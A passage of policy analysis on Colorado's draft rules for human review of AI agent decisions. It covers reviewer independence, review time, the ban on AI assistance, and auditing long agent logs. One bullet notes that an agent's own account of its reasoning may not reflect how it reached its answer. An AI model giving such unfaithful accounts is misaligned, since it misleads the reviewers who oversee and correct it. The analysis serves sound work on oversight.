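Colorado's draft requires less than this, since its independent reviewer is a different employee of the same company. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A second employee may share the company's interest in confirming the first decision even without a personal stake in it. The draft's protection against retaliation is therefore important, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the system should not hurt a reviewer who is measured on how many cases she finishes.

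#### Time

Colorado limits how long an applicant can wait but doesn't require the reviewer to spend a minimum amount of time on the case. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each default judgment request against more than a dozen requirements. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one part of the researchers' sample, although six had major defects. In the experiment, law students working without AI had up to ten minutes and rejected 73% of the cases with such defects.

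The students also had a checklist, and there were few defective cases, so extra time was not necessarily why they found errors the court had missed. But the court had trained lawyers and a legal duty to check, so a landlord's employee seems unlikely to do well in less time. A fixed minimum review time would be crude, because two pay slips take a few minutes to check and a year of bank statements takes much longer. The review times that the August draft makes deployers record are a more flexible check.

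#### No AI assistance

The evidence for the ban on automated help is the weakest. The Los Angeles students worked faster and more accurately with AI, especially when they had to search many pages for a particular fact.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. In the study, people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but produced no significant gain where it was wrong. The reviews people request will include many cases in which the agent was wrong, and an assistant built on the same model might well repeat its mistake.

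How much software helps reviewers depends on what it does. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting relevant passages cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone brought no benefit. They also cite research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong answers. A narrower rule could let reviewers use software that finds and quotes the original documents, but forbid them from asking it whether to reject the applicant. This would keep most of the ban's purpose and make long files manageable.

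### Reviewing a long chain of actions

The rental case is easy to review because the employee can ignore most of what the agent did. She adds up two pay slips, compares the total with the minimum and sees that the rejection was wrong. She needs the log only if she also wants to know why the error happened.

Some decisions have no such shortcut. Suppose a lender's agent takes 400 steps before refusing a small business owner a personal loan. It reads and categorizes two years of her bank transactions, searches for her business online and asks a second agent to estimate her future income. She says the estimate is too low. The reviewer has to find out which of the 400 steps made it low, or personally redo the estimate.

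The Los Angeles audit gives a rough idea of how long review takes. Trained research assistants took an average of 14.1 minutes to check a case file of about 55 pages. If each step of the lender's agent filled one page, a reviewer working at the same pace would need about 100 minutes. Reviewing a hundred requests a week would take more than four full-time employees. Careful reviewers can also disagree. The assistants applied detailed written guidelines to the same documents, but their initial judgements agreed only 88% of the time on whether a case had a properly supported date of last payment and met the time limit for suing.

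An agent's log is harder to use than a court file in several ways.

- **Omissions.** The log records the documents that the agent opened. A reviewer has to notice that it never opened the second pay slip, which is difficult unless she also has a list of everything the applicant sent.
- **Stated reasons.** Some logs include the agent's own account of its reasoning. Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it actually reached its answer. The reviewer could read a sensible reason for excluding a payment and look no further.
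- **Changing sources.** If the agent relied on a web page or a live account balance, the reviewer may find something different there six weeks later. She needs a copy of what the agent saw.
- **Several agents.** The second agent may belong to another company, which may keep a separate log or none.

Staufer and colleagues found that many products don't record enough. Colorado's duty to keep compliance records for three years helps only if the deployer has chosen an agent that records its steps or configured one to do so.

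Better logs would make some of this practical. If the lender's agent linked each figure in its estimate to a transaction, the reviewer could trace the largest figures back to their sources. She might find within ten minutes that the agent had classified income from the owner's main client as a one-off payment. The citations in the Los Angeles tool work the same way, and a lender could require such links when it buys the agent. Colorado's ban might not stop her from searching the log, since the Act excludes databases from its definition of ADMT, but asking another AI system to find the faulty step would probably violate the ban.

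Comparisons between people are even harder to review. A hiring agent might interview 200 candidates by chat, ask each one different follow-up questions and rank them. If the candidate ranked 40th asks for a review, an employee can read that interview in a few minutes, but can't tell whether the rank is right without reading many of the others, and those candidates did not answer the same questions. The employee could instead set the ranking aside and interview the candidate in person or by phone. That would give the candidate a real second assessment, though the employer might argue that doing it for everyone who asks is not commercially reasonable.
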